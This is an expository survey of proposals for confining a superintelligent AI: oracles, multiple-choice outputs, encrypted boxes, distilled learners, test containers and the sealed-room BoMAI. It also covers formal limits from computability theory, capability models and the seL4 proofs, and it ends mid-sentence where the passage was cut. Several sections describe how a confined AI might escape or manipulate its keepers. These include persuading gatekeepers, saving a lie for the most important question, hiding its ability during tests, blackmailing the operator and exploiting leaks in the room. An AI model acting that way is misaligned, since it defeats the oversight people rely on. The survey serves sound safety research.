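From about 2010, several researchers who took the critics' objections seriously still tried to design ways to confine a superintelligence. Most accepted that it could manipulate people and find flaws its designers had missed, so they tried to restrict what it could output, what information it had, or what it could gain from the outside world.

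### Restricting the answers

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analysed the simplest arrangement in a 2012 article, *Thinking Inside the Box*. This was the oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions, and does so in text. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, covers the possible safeguards.

The physical precautions are a metal cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker, perhaps explosives, and no moving parts for the oracle to control. Armstrong prefers crude precautions, because an oracle might defeat an advanced electronic lock but could not break through a wall without limbs. The designers can also limit its answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". This slows manipulation but doesn't prevent it, because each further question gives the oracle another chance to pass a message, and even truthful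 answers can steer people. Restarting the oracle from the same state after each run stops it from carrying some kinds of plan over to the next run. Armstrong expects less from limiting what the oracle reads, because it can deduce a great deal from the questions it is asked, and nobody can calculate how much.

He also suggests checking a random sample of the oracle's answers. People ask only questions they could answer themselves given enough time, then pick perhaps a thousand of the replies at random and check them thoroughly. If all thousand are right, they can be about 95% confident that the oracle gets fewer than three answers in a thousand wrong. That inference holds for any oracle, however intelligent, provided it cannot predict the sample and the checkers recognize a wrong answer. But the test limits only how often the oracle lies. An oracle that lied once in a million answers would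 pass 99.9% of the time, and an intelligent one could save its lie for the most important question.

Armstrong expected most future progress to come from shaping the oracle's motivations. But even a motivation to stay in the box is hard to define, because the definition must allow waste heat to leave the box but not a laser beam. He found the exercise "generally discouraging" but still thought oracles safer than AIs that act. One of his reasons was that groups with opposed values could agree on what a safe oracle is, whereas each group would want a freely acting AI to have that group's values.

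The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI in another 2012 article, *Leakproofing the Singularity*. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) says that an AI that might persuade people to release it can be limited to a small number of multiple-choice questions. This is close to Lampson's masking rule, because the questioners write every possible answer and the program only picks among them. Ten questions with four options each still let the program choose among about a million combinations of answers, including the most harmful one. Babcock and colleagues call the method effective but say it severely reduces the AI's usefulness.

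### Encrypting the program

Paul Christiano, who later became known for his work on AI alignment, proposed in 2010 that cryptography could do most of the confining. He relied on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it and produces an encrypted result. Craig Gentry had recently found the first such scheme. The design works as follows:

1. The owners encrypt the AI's code along with any data it needs, and keep the secret key well away from the machine.
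2. The machine runs the encrypted AI, which writes an answer that is also encrypted.
3. The owners destroy the AI.
4. A checking program, running under the same encryption, tests the answer and produces one encrypted bit, pass or fail. The owners decrypt that bit.
5. Only if the answer has passed do they let anything more out.

In Christiano's main example, the answer is the code of a second AI, and the check is whether that AI is certifiably friendly. The owners would then run the second AI under encryption as well and decrypt only its output.

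The security argument covers any program the owners might encrypt. If running the AI had an effect on the world that a feasible computation could detect, someone could use that effect to tell the encrypted AI apart from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. Breaking it is infeasible if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard enough. The argument also covers Lampson's example of a program that signals by varying the load on the machine, because the machine performs the same operations whatever the encrypted data contain.

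However intelligent the AI is, it could break the encryption in Christiano's design only if the underlying lattice problem has a fast solution that nobody has found. The secret key needs more care, because computations that use it can leak traces of it as radiation. But the design depends most on the program that checks the AI's answers. If a problem has one correct answer that the program can verify, the AI can only give that answer or fail, but if many answers would pass, the AI can choose among them. Nobody had a test for friendliness, and Christiano acknowledged that certifying it was probably very hard.

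His follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, compares the AI to a genie that wants to destroy civilization and can speak only through a filter its owner controls. The owner can alter or block every message but cannot make the genie help. Encryption has the same limit, because it can stop an AI from communicating without making it produce useful output.

### Restricting what it knows

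*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposed controlling what a superintelligent system knows. Drexler, whose faith in confinement Vinge had attacked, says early conversations with the capability designer Mark Miller helped shape the idea.

Eric Drexler's 2015 report "MDL Intelligence Distillation" assumes that developers already have an AI that can improve other AIs, and that they do not understand how it works. They tell it to rewrite an AI like itself to be as small as possible, measured by minimum description length (MDL), while keeping its ability to learn. Facts take up space, so the rewriting should discard them. An infant can learn any language without already knowing its words, and a system without vocabulary cannot guess whether its users speak Chinese, English or Klingon. Plans for acting on the outside world also need specific facts, so they should disappear too.

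The developers then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one narrow subject, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft. They can return each copy to its saved state after every task, so that it carries nothing over to the next. Several specialists can work together on larger problems, passing each other designs and specifications, while another specialist talks to the users.

Drexler says that the method assumes a "non-adversarial context", meaning that the first AI is not working against its developers. Without that assumption, the developers would be relying on the most dangerous system to do the safety work. In partial reply to this worry, he says that a rewriting process can replace a suspiciously complicated structure with a new, compact one without the need to understand the original. However, no general method can confirm that a program is the shortest one for its job,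 so the developers could not be sure that the first AI had left nothing extra in the program.

Drexler admits that developers may find it extraordinarily hard to judge how much a specialist could infer from what they teach it, and he warns that safe specialists could form an unsafe system when combined. He therefore does not claim that the techniques ensure safety. Unlike capability designers, who limit what a program can do with its knowledge, Drexler limits the knowledge itself, and a more intelligent program needs less knowledge to reach the same conclusion.

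### A container for tests

Babcock and colleagues had a more modest aim. They wanted developers to be able to test an AI of unknown ability and unknown goals without the test itself causing harm. They list six things that a container should do:

- prevent unintended input and output, including radio interference and data left over on a disk
- stop the AI from altering the logs and debugging information that people use to study it
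- support reliable checks that shut the AI down if it behaves wrongly
- make every run repeatable
- let developers restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards
- keep simultaneous tests from communicating with each other

No software available in 2016 met all six. They proposed layering existing tools, so that an AI that got through one would face another, and adding alarms so that developers could stop it in between. They also distinguished light, medium and heavy containment by how much each burdened developers, and thought that the AI research of their day needed only the light kind. The three also wrote a sequel, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017).

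The container enforces rules about who may communicate with the AI, but developers have to choose the rules, and the right ones depend on how intelligent the AI is. Babcock and colleagues say that nobody should converse with an AI past some level of intelligence, and that at a higher level even its logs need careful handling. Developers would learn the AI's level by testing it. But Babcock and colleagues also predict that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass the test and to control it. An AI that hid its ability could therefore lead its developers to choose too weak a container. Babcock and colleagues require the container to stay secure even if the AI is much more intelligent than anyone expected, but the layers and alarms they propose do not prove that any particular container would.

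### Sealing in the operator

The most thoroughly worked-out design is boxed myopic artificial intelligence (BoMAI), which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. They want to remove the danger that a very capable learner could get the most reward by taking over the world and then controlling its own reward.

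BoMAI runs in episodes on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. During an episode, it shows text on a screen, and the operator enters text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of zero. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The next episode starts only when an operator is in the room and the door is locked.

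This applies Lampson's transitivity rule to a person. BoMAI in effect calls the operator, an untrusted party who might act on its messages, so the operator must be confined too. But Lampson assumed a program that forgets everything between calls, and an operator who walks out remembers the conversation. The room therefore delays BoMAI's influence on the world until the episode is over. For safety after that, Cohen and colleagues rely on an argument about what BoMAI has reason to do:

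1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. So no particular effect on the outside world helps BoMAI get the reward it is seeking.

Their sketch of the room shows how much the second step demands. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap and a metal cage around the whole. They type by blocking laser beams and cannot reach the computer's hardware. A rise in pressure in either gap erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. The design assumes that information can cross space only as vibrations in matter, as pieces of matter, as light or as gravitational waves. That list must be complete, as Lampson's list of channels had to be. The hardest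 channel to block is vibration through whatever holds up the glass box. The paper suggests a method for blocking it but gives no finished design.

### How BoMAI learns that the outside does not matter

The four-step argument describes the real situation, but BoMAI acts on a model of the world that it learns from experience. Cohen and colleagues noticed that two models could fit all its experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number that the operator enters. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody might alter after the door opens. If BoMAI acted on the second model, it might try to trick the operator into having the memory changed.

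A penalty on memory is meant to steer BoMAI away from models in which outside events determine the reward. Each model has limited memory that it can use during an episode and unlimited memory that it can use only between episodes. A model that bases the reward on outside events must work out those events before it reports the reward, so it has to do this within the limited memory. Before BoMAI has seen any evidence, it gives a model with ℓ cells of limited memory a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with a weight 10²⁰ times smaller.

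They call a model benign if the reward it predicts for an episode does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their main theorem is that, from some episode onward, BoMAI will always use a benign model, with a probability that its designers can bring as close to 1 as they like by making β small enough. The proof has three parts. With enough experience, BoMAI's chosen model becomes accurate. A small enough β almost certainly rules out, in the long run, models that need more memory than the true one. Every accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one, so only benign models remain.

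The last of these is an assumption, which Cohen and colleagues support with a small survey of ten standard test environments, from simple balancing tasks to simulated walking robots. Successful programs tended to use larger neural networks in larger environments. However, two of the walking tasks were the same size by the survey's measure, yet one program's network was four times as wide as the other's. Cohen and colleagues say the survey does not settle the matter. They found no data for a better test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contained it.

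Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, gave the same result and tightened the penalty. The earlier penalty counted only memory cells, but a model can also store information in the internal states of the machine that runs it, so the later penalty counts those too.

### Does BoMAI really gain nothing?

If the room is sealed and BoMAI uses a benign model, the conclusion follows, because an event after the episode cannot change a reward that the operator has already given. A more intelligent BoMAI would understand this better, so here more intelligence supports the guarantee.

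However, the argument doesn't protect against a flaw in the room. If BoMAI found a way to affect the outside world during an episode, the second step would be false, and BoMAI would have a reason to use the flaw if doing so could raise its reward. Its lack of ambition depends on the room being secure, so it can't serve as a backup if the room fails.

BoMAI also has a strong incentive to influence the operator inside the room. The operator sets the reward partly by predicting what will happen outside, such as whether a proposed medicine will work. Because the reward depends on that prediction and not on the actual result, BoMAI will give answers that convince the operator, and it has no stake in what happens when the operator leaves and acts on them.

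Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not consider deception dangerous. They say that if an answer proves faulty, the operators learn from it and can ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its new proposal. This works if people discover their mistakes and survive them. A harmful answer could still do serious damage if it happened to be convincing.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. But the operator then gets no use out of that episode, and they acknowledge that an operator might serve as BoMAI's agent without knowing it.

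The 2021 paper proposes two variants meant to produce correct answers, not just convincing ones. In one, two agents in the same room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent receives no reward and tries to make the operator's forecasts of real events more accurate. A separate prediction program keeps the agent from believing that it can influence those events.

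The theorem covers one algorithm, not every program that could run in the room, so it does not guarantee that confinement holds however intelligent the program is. A program that cared about later episodes would have a reason to influence the operator's life outside the room. The theorem also establishes nothing definite about the period before BoMAI settles on a benign model. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn, well before it could make elaborate plans, that an open door means no more reward, but they call this reasoning informal. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, so any practical version would need its own analysis.

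### What each design takes for granted

In the table, a dagger (†) marks an assumption that could hold for one program but fail for a more intelligent one. Whether an unmarked assumption is true does not depend on the program's intelligence. The question mark shows a doubtful case.

| Proposal | Software | Hardware | Output channel | Human | Program's goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues' oracle | Each restart wipes what the oracle has learned | The cage and bunker leave it no physical way to act | Short answers carry too little to manipulate anyone † | Gatekeepers resist persuasion and checkers recognize wrong answers † | Rules or training make it want to stay inside and tell the truth † |
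| Yampolskiy's multiple choice | The system accepts only the listed answers | Timing and load carry no message | The program cannot do serious harm by its choice of answers † | Questioners foresee where each combination of answers may lead them † | None |
| Christiano's encrypted AI | The encryption has no fast solution (?) | No trace of the secret key reaches the AI | The checking program passes nothing harmful † | Owners decrypt nothing that has not passed | None for safety, but the AI must be willing to help |
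| Drexler's distilled learners | Rewriting removes unneeded knowledge and plans † | Storage restores the saved state exactly | Specialists do not add up to a dangerous whole † | Teachers can judge what a learner will infer † | The first AI is not working against its developers † |
| Babcock and colleagues' container | At least one layer holds until an alarm stops the AI † | Developers can restore every device to a clean state | Developers notice messages or attacks hidden in the output † | Developers judge the AI's ability well enough to set the rules † | None |
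| Cohen and colleagues' BoMAI | The computer runs exactly the specified algorithm | The sealed room leaks almost nothing | Everything leaves through the operator, after the episode | Operators discover bad advice before it does lasting harm † | It seeks only current reward, and harmful models need more memory |

Only Christiano's design has no dagger in the human column, because its owners see nothing until an answer has passed the check. A program judges the answer instead, so the dagger is in the output column. That dagger would not be needed for a question whose answer a program can verify completely.

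### What became of the designs

Most of the proposals were only plans, and later reviews were discouraging. According to *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the containment literature, the language for describing containment was not yet precise enough for practical use. Yampolskiy himself wrote in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that researchers had found boxing unlikely to succeed, and concluded that powerful AI systems cannot be contained. His evidence was a mathematical proof about arbitrary programs and the opinions of other researchers, including Chalmers's remark about leakproof systems. Those opinions are weak evidence against a design such as Christiano's, which lets out only what passes a check.

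More than a decade later, someone still planned to implement Christiano's idea. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes encryption schemes that might hold a superintelligence with perfect secrecy, meaning that no amount of computing power could break them. Its author had begun studying the necessary mathematics and programming in September 2023, about four months earlier. Perfect secrecy would remove the question mark from the table, but the schemes work only on quantum computers.

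Karp (2026) also proposed putting a filter between an AI and everyone else, using a proxy that carries all of the agent's messages. But the proxy is meant for agents that act on their users' behalf, which an oracle never does.

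## What can be proved about a program nobody can predict

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) turns into a theorem the intuition that if nobody can predict what a program will do, nobody can guarantee anything about it. The theorem starts from the halting problem, which is to decide, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer correctly in every case, though many individual programs are easy to settle.

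### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that somebody has written a perfect harm checker. It takes any program and its input, and after a finite time it correctly answers whether running the program would harm humans. They show that such a checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Pick any program T and any input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two lines. The first runs T on I. The second calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
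3. Running T on I harms nobody, because T is an abstract machine with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it reaches its second line, which happens exactly when T halts.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker, with T and I as its input. If the checker answers "harmful", T halts. If it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The checker would thus settle the halting problem for every T and I. Nothing can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

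To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program and that at least one harmful operation is available to it. Their control procedure runs a program if and only if the checker clears it, so the procedure cannot exist without the checker. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that people waiting for a verdict might not know whether the algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI.

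The proof barely depends on intelligence. HaltHarm is two lines long, and the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the argument to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which extends Turing's result from halting to other properties of what programs do. The response argues that engineers need to judge only the programs they mean to run, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can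 prove or refute every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run arbitrary programs inside itself. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't do so, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. That helps developers who can choose how to write the program, but it is much less help to Lampson's customer, who receives a program somebody else wrote and cannot check it. CSER also concedes that a program may be predictable in principle but too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

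### Refusing instead of predicting

The customer can instead isolate the program, and the proof contains an example. Its third step treats T as harmless because T has no connection to the world. Isolation is enough for every possible T, including those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Suppose the customer runs HaltHarm in a box that blocks any call to HarmHumans. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never makes the call. If T halts, HaltHarm makes the call and the box blocks it. The box can do this without determining in advance whether T will halt.

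This does not contradict the theorem, because Alfonseca and colleagues set a stricter requirement. Their control procedure must decide before the program starts, and it must allow every harmless program. The theorem shows that any checker that always answers will sometimes be wrong, but all its errors can be rejections of harmless programs. A checker that rejects everything, for example, never clears a harmful program. The question is how much useful work a box can allow if its only mistakes are to block what is harmless.

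Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a box of this kind can enforce. His monitor watches a program step by step and halts it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work in this way. The monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. A policy must therefore meet three conditions:

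- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that the program might have made.
- A good ending never excuses a forbidden beginning, since the program might stop before it reaches the ending.
- Every run that breaks the policy breaks it at some definite step.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property. Informally, it requires that some specified bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block any messages it tries to send.

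This rule holds for every program, however intelligent, provided the monitor observes every relevant step, can halt the program and is protected from tampering by the program. Observing every step is difficult because, as Schneider warns, a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the designers have to identify them all.

The rule also stops harmless programs. For example, the monitor halts a program that reads a recipe and then tries to send a weather report. Schneider observes that a monitor can always enforce a stricter policy than the one its owner wants, but that doing so forbids runs that would have been acceptable; the strictest policy forbids every run.

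HarmHumans avoids this problem only because it is a single named operation, so the box can refuse it and allow everything else. Real harm seldom corresponds to a named operation that a monitor can look for. The same message may be useless to one reader and disastrous if another reads it. The monitor must decide whether to release the message before its effect is known, and halting the program afterward doesn't retrieve it.

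Schneider gives a similar example. A rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource forbids a definite bad event, but his kind of monitor cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts a program.

Some harms fail the conditions more directly. A program has leaked a secret if its output would have differed had the secret been different, so the monitor would have to compare runs. Other harms come from doing nothing. In Schneider's example, a shop has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it cannot make the shop deliver them.

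So a monitor can't enforce the policy "do no harm." Somebody has to replace it with a list of actions to refuse, and the guarantee is then only that the monitor will refuse those actions. The monitor can't determine whether refusing them prevents the harm.

### When nobody can predict the rules

A list of forbidden actions is harder to write when programs can pass rights to each other. A colleague who is given the right to read a file may be able to pass that right to somebody else. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone can predict where a right might end up.

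They represented a system as a table of subjects and objects, like the one described earlier, and a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, a command may let the owner of a file give another subject the right to read it. The subjects can use the commands in any order, so the analysis covers every program they might run. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before.

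No procedure can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. Harrison and colleagues prove this by building a table that imitates a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

1. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and owns the subject that represents the next cell.
2. The symbol in a cell is a right that its subject holds over itself. The subject at the machine's current position holds another right over itself, which represents the machine's current state.
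3. Each command carries out one move of the machine. If the machine moves beyond the used part of the tape, the command creates a new subject.
4. The machine's final state is a right that nobody holds at the start. This right leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No procedure can decide in general whether the right will leak, because none can decide in general whether a Turing machine will reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues also imitate a Turing machine that can run any other, and so obtain one fixed set of commands for which no procedure can decide the question for every starting table.

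Restricting the commands can make the question decidable. If no command can create anything, a procedure for answering it exists, but it probably takes exponential time. A procedure also exists if each command makes only one change, but this rules out even a command that creates a file and makes the file's creator its owner. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this case is. According to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, the question is decidable in systems that never delete anything if each command checks for only one right, but not if commands may check for two.

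This result concerns a different kind of unpredictability from the one in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. Harrison and colleagues ask what the rules would permit if every subject did its worst, as an arrangement-only bound does, rather than what any program will do. Even that question may have no computable answer. Refusing actions instead of predicting programs therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the rules are simple enough for somebody to work out what they allow. Harrison and colleagues did not think this should discourage people who verify operating systems, because those people can study particular systems or restricted classes of them.

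### Taking and granting

According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder presented such a class in the same year, a system in which the question can be answered in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the system. Snyder (1980) developed it further in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

The take-grant model draws a system as a graph. Its points are subjects, which can act, and objects, which cannot. An arrow from one point to another shows which rights the first holds over the second. Two of these rights, take and grant, govern how all rights spread. A subject x can change the graph in four ways:

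- **Take.** If x holds a take right over y, and y holds some right over z, then x can acquire that right over z.
- **Grant.** If x holds a grant right over y, and also holds some right over z, then x can give y that right over z.
- **Create.** x can create a new subject or object and hold whatever rights it likes over it.
- **Remove.** x can give up any right it holds.

Two predicates, each true or false of a given starting graph, describe what these rules can lead to. The predicate can-share(α, p, q) is true if some sequence of steps ends with p holding the right α over q, assuming every subject is willing to help. The predicate can-steal(α, p, q) is true if p starts without that right and can get it through some sequence in which no one who held the right at the start grants it to anybody.

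Snyder shows that a subject p can steal a right exactly when p lacks that right, something else holds it, and p could come to hold a take right over that holder. Whether p can steal the right and whether it could come to hold the take right both depend on whether the starting graph contains certain paths of take and grant arrows. A computer can search for these paths in linear time, even though subjects can keep creating new points without limit.

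Suppose P is a confined program, C is a clerk program and B is a bank account. C holds the right to make payments from B, and nothing else holds any right over B.

Suppose first that P holds a take right over C. In practice, this might mean that P can read and use the list where C keeps its capabilities. P can then take the payment right from C in one step, which requires hardly any intelligence. C does nothing in that step, so its code makes no difference, however careful it is.

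Suppose instead that C holds a grant right over P, and that there are no other take or grant rights. C can now give P the payment right, but P cannot take or steal it, because theft requires a take right over C. Nobody holds one or can make one, since subjects can create rights only over new things and can otherwise only copy existing rights. P therefore gets the payment right only if C grants it, so P's intelligence can matter only through its influence on C.

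Finally, suppose that no chain of take and grant rights joins P to C, whichever way the arrows point. Then no program can get the payment right to P. Unconnected groups of objects stay separate in Miller and Shapiro's model for much the same reason. Taking and granting copy a right only between two points that a take or grant right already joins, so they cannot move the payment right out of the group connected to C or link that group to P's. Creating something adds it to its creator's group, and removing rights can only split groups. The proof covers every sequence of steps by every subject, including C.

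If the arrows point the other way, so that P holds a grant right over C or C holds a take right over P, the right can still reach P, but both P and C must act. The table gives the shortest method in each case.

| Connection at the start | How the payment right reaches P | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| P holds a take right over C | P takes it | P |
| C holds a grant right over P | C grants it | C |
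| P holds a grant right over C | P creates a drop box and grants C a grant right over it. C puts the payment right in, and P takes it out. | P and C |
| C holds a take right over P | P creates a drop box, and C takes from P a grant right over it. C puts the payment right in, and P takes it out. | P and C |
| No chain of take and grant rights | It cannot | Nobody can do it |

The object-capability rules described earlier effectively rule out the first row, because no program may look inside another's private state. They allow transfers between programs only when the holder takes part.

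### Counting the conspirators

Snyder's word "steal" can mislead, because the thief may still need the victim's help. The definition forbids C to grant the payment right, but C may grant other rights. Suppose C holds a grant right over P and a take right over a directory D, and D holds a take right over C. C doesn't grant P the payment right, but does grant P its take right over D. P then takes D's take right over C and uses it to take the payment right from C. This is theft by Snyder's definition, even though P needed C's grant. Snyder allows for such cases because someone could trick the holder of a right into taking part.

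To find out how much help a transfer needs, Snyder counts its conspirators, the subjects that must take at least one of the steps. He first works out how far each subject can reach. A subject's access set contains the subject itself and every point that it can take rights from or grant rights to by using the take and grant arrows in their forward direction. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Choose a path of take and grant arrows along which the right could travel from its holder to the recipient.
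2. Find the smallest number of access sets that cover the path, so that each pair of neighbours on it lies within at least one set. The subject at the centre of each set is a conspirator.
3. Add one for every subject where the right would otherwise get stuck. For example, if both neighbours can only grant rights to a subject, they can put the right in but cannot get it out, so that subject has to act too.

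Snyder proves that this number of conspirators is necessary and sufficient for a transfer along the path. The count is one in each of the table's first two rows and two in each of the next two. In the third row, P's access set covers both P and C, but P can only put rights into C, so C must act too.

The number of conspirators alone is not enough to tell whether a guarantee depends on C, since the single conspirator is P in the first row and C in the second. If a transfer needs two or more conspirators, P cannot make it alone, but if it needs only one, somebody has to check which one it is.

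There is a simple way to check. Redraw C as an object, so that it keeps its rights but can no longer act, and calculate can-share again. There are three possible results:

- P can still get the right. Then a guarantee that it won't is false for at least one program P, and trusting C does not help. The designer has to change the graph.
- P could get the right before, but cannot now. Then the guarantee holds for every program P, as long as C never takes the steps that would pass the right on. This is a behavioural bound, and C is the deputy on whom it depends.
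- P could not get the right even when C could act. Then the guarantee holds for every program P and every clerk C.

Harrison and colleagues similarly recommended removing "reliable" subjects from the table before testing whether a right can leak, because otherwise the answer is trivially yes whenever an owner can give the right away. In this example, making C passive is better than removing it, because removing it would also hide the payment right that P might take from C.

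A high count is weaker protection than it may appear, because it measures how many subjects must act but not how hard it is to make them act. If three clerks must all act before P gets the payment right, Snyder's method counts three conspirators, whether they are three people with different habits or three copies of the same program. One well-chosen message might fool all three copies.

The predicates also cover only permissions, so they can miss part of P's authority, just as someone auditing permissions would miss the copying of the Unix password file. Bishop adds a second set of rules for such flows of information and, in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1996), counts the subjects who must act for information to travel, as Snyder had done for rights.

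Bishop also distinguishes safety from security. A model is safe if no sequence of its rules leads to the forbidden transfer. A real system is secure only if its model is safe and the system implements that model correctly. The proof about P, C and B shows that the model is safe, but showing that a computer follows the model would take further evidence, such as a machine-checked proof of the actual system.

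## Proofs about real kernels and processors, and what they take for granted

A safe model offers protection only if a real system follows it. Researchers have tried to show that the EROS operating system, the seL4 kernel and processors that handle capabilities in hardware follow such models. Their proofs cover every program that could run inside the boundary, but they assume facts about the machine and its setup that nobody has proved.

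### EROS checks capabilities and ignores code

EROS is a capability operating system that Jonathan Shapiro, Miller's co-author, built as a redesign of an older one called KeyKOS. It starts new programs through a component called the constructor, which does the job of the factory in the calculator example. On a mailing list, Shapiro (2005), in *Re: confinement with endogenous verification*, explained the constructor to another programmer, Brian Brunswick. Whoever asks for a new program can learn from the constructor whether that program will be confined. The constructor answers yes if every capability that the program would start with belongs to one of two groups:

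- capabilities that the requester supplied
- capabilities that are transitively read-only, meaning that the program can look at things through them but can never change anything, even by following a chain of further capabilities

The kernel enforces the read-only condition. UNSW's *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002) explains that if a program uses a capability with this restriction to fetch another, the fetched capability becomes read-only in the same way. A capability for sending messages to another process ordinarily fails the test, since a message could carry the requester's data away.

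Shapiro and Weber proved in 2000 that this check is enough. Let K be the capabilities that the program starts with, R the transitively read-only ones and A the ones that the requester supplied. In outline, the theorem is that for every program p:

K ⊆ R ∪ A ⟹ changes(p) ⊆ reach(A)

Here changes(p) is everything outside p that p could ever alter, and reach(A) is everything that any program could alter starting from A. The constructor never reads p's code, so p's intelligence doesn't affect the result. The theorem covers only what a program does through the system's official operations, so it leaves out covert channels.

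The theorem is about a model of EROS. Shapiro said that his group had also checked the real code against the model with an automatic search through its possible states, and that bugs were "certainly" still possible. Sewell and colleagues point out that nobody formally connected the proof to the code. Shapiro still thought EROS was much better off than systems that follow POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. He said POSIX has no complete definition of correct behaviour, so nobody can ask whether such a system is correct.

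### What a component of seL4 can change

seL4's developers did connect their proofs to the code. They first spent about 25 person-years proving functional correctness, which means that the C code never does anything that a much simpler abstract specification does not allow. They could then prove security properties of the specification and carry the results over to the C code.

The integrity theorem, which limits what a component can change, is one of these results. It has a companion called authority confinement, which limits what rights a component can gain. Both begin with a policy, a graph whose points are components and whose arrows show what each may do to the others, such as read from them or send them messages. A running system may contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so the policy is a simplified upper limit on them. Suppose that component c calls the kernel when the system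 is in state s, and that the kernel finishes in state s′. Leaving out some technical conditions, the two theorems for a policy P are:

fits(s, P) ∧ wellformed(P, c) ⟹ integrity(P, c, s, s′) ∧ fits(s′, P)

A state fits the policy if every right that exists in it appears in the graph. The integrity part means that each object is unchanged, belongs to c, or has changed in a way that the policy allows c to change it. For instance, if c may only send messages to another component, c can at most fill that component's message buffer and wake it up. Because s′ also fits the policy, the theorems apply to the next call and to every call c makes after that.

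The policy has to be well-formed, which rules out giving c complete control over a separate component, since c could then make that component act for it. The condition also treats any two components that can pass capabilities to each other as completely controlling each other, so they have to count as one. Sewell and colleagues compare this with a take-grant analysis, in which rights can eventually spread through any connected group. They had tried twice to derive seL4's security from the take-grant model. Both attempts got stuck because a single kernel call corresponds to several take-grant steps, and a capability that one step needs may have moved or disappeared by then.

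Proving the two theorems took about ten person-months and revealed no violation in the kernel. An earlier proof had already revealed a few in the specification, including read-only capabilities for controlling running threads, which made little sense. The developers removed those rights.

Sewell and colleagues use a network-switching device as an example. Its policy is well-formed for the Linux component but not for the router manager. They therefore apply the theorems while Linux runs, reason directly about the router manager's code while that runs, and then apply the theorems again, with a new policy if the router manager has changed the connections.

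### What a component of seL4 can learn

Integrity does not stop Lampson's service from leaking its customer's accounts. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues studied such leaks in their 2013 paper, *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*. They divided a system into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and asked when one partition can learn about another.

Schneider's monitor could not compare two runs to detect a leak, but a proof can compare them before anything runs. Take two possible states of the system, s and t, that look identical to partition u. Partition p is about to run, and s′ and t′ are the states after its next step. Setting aside a condition on the scheduler, the heart of the property is:

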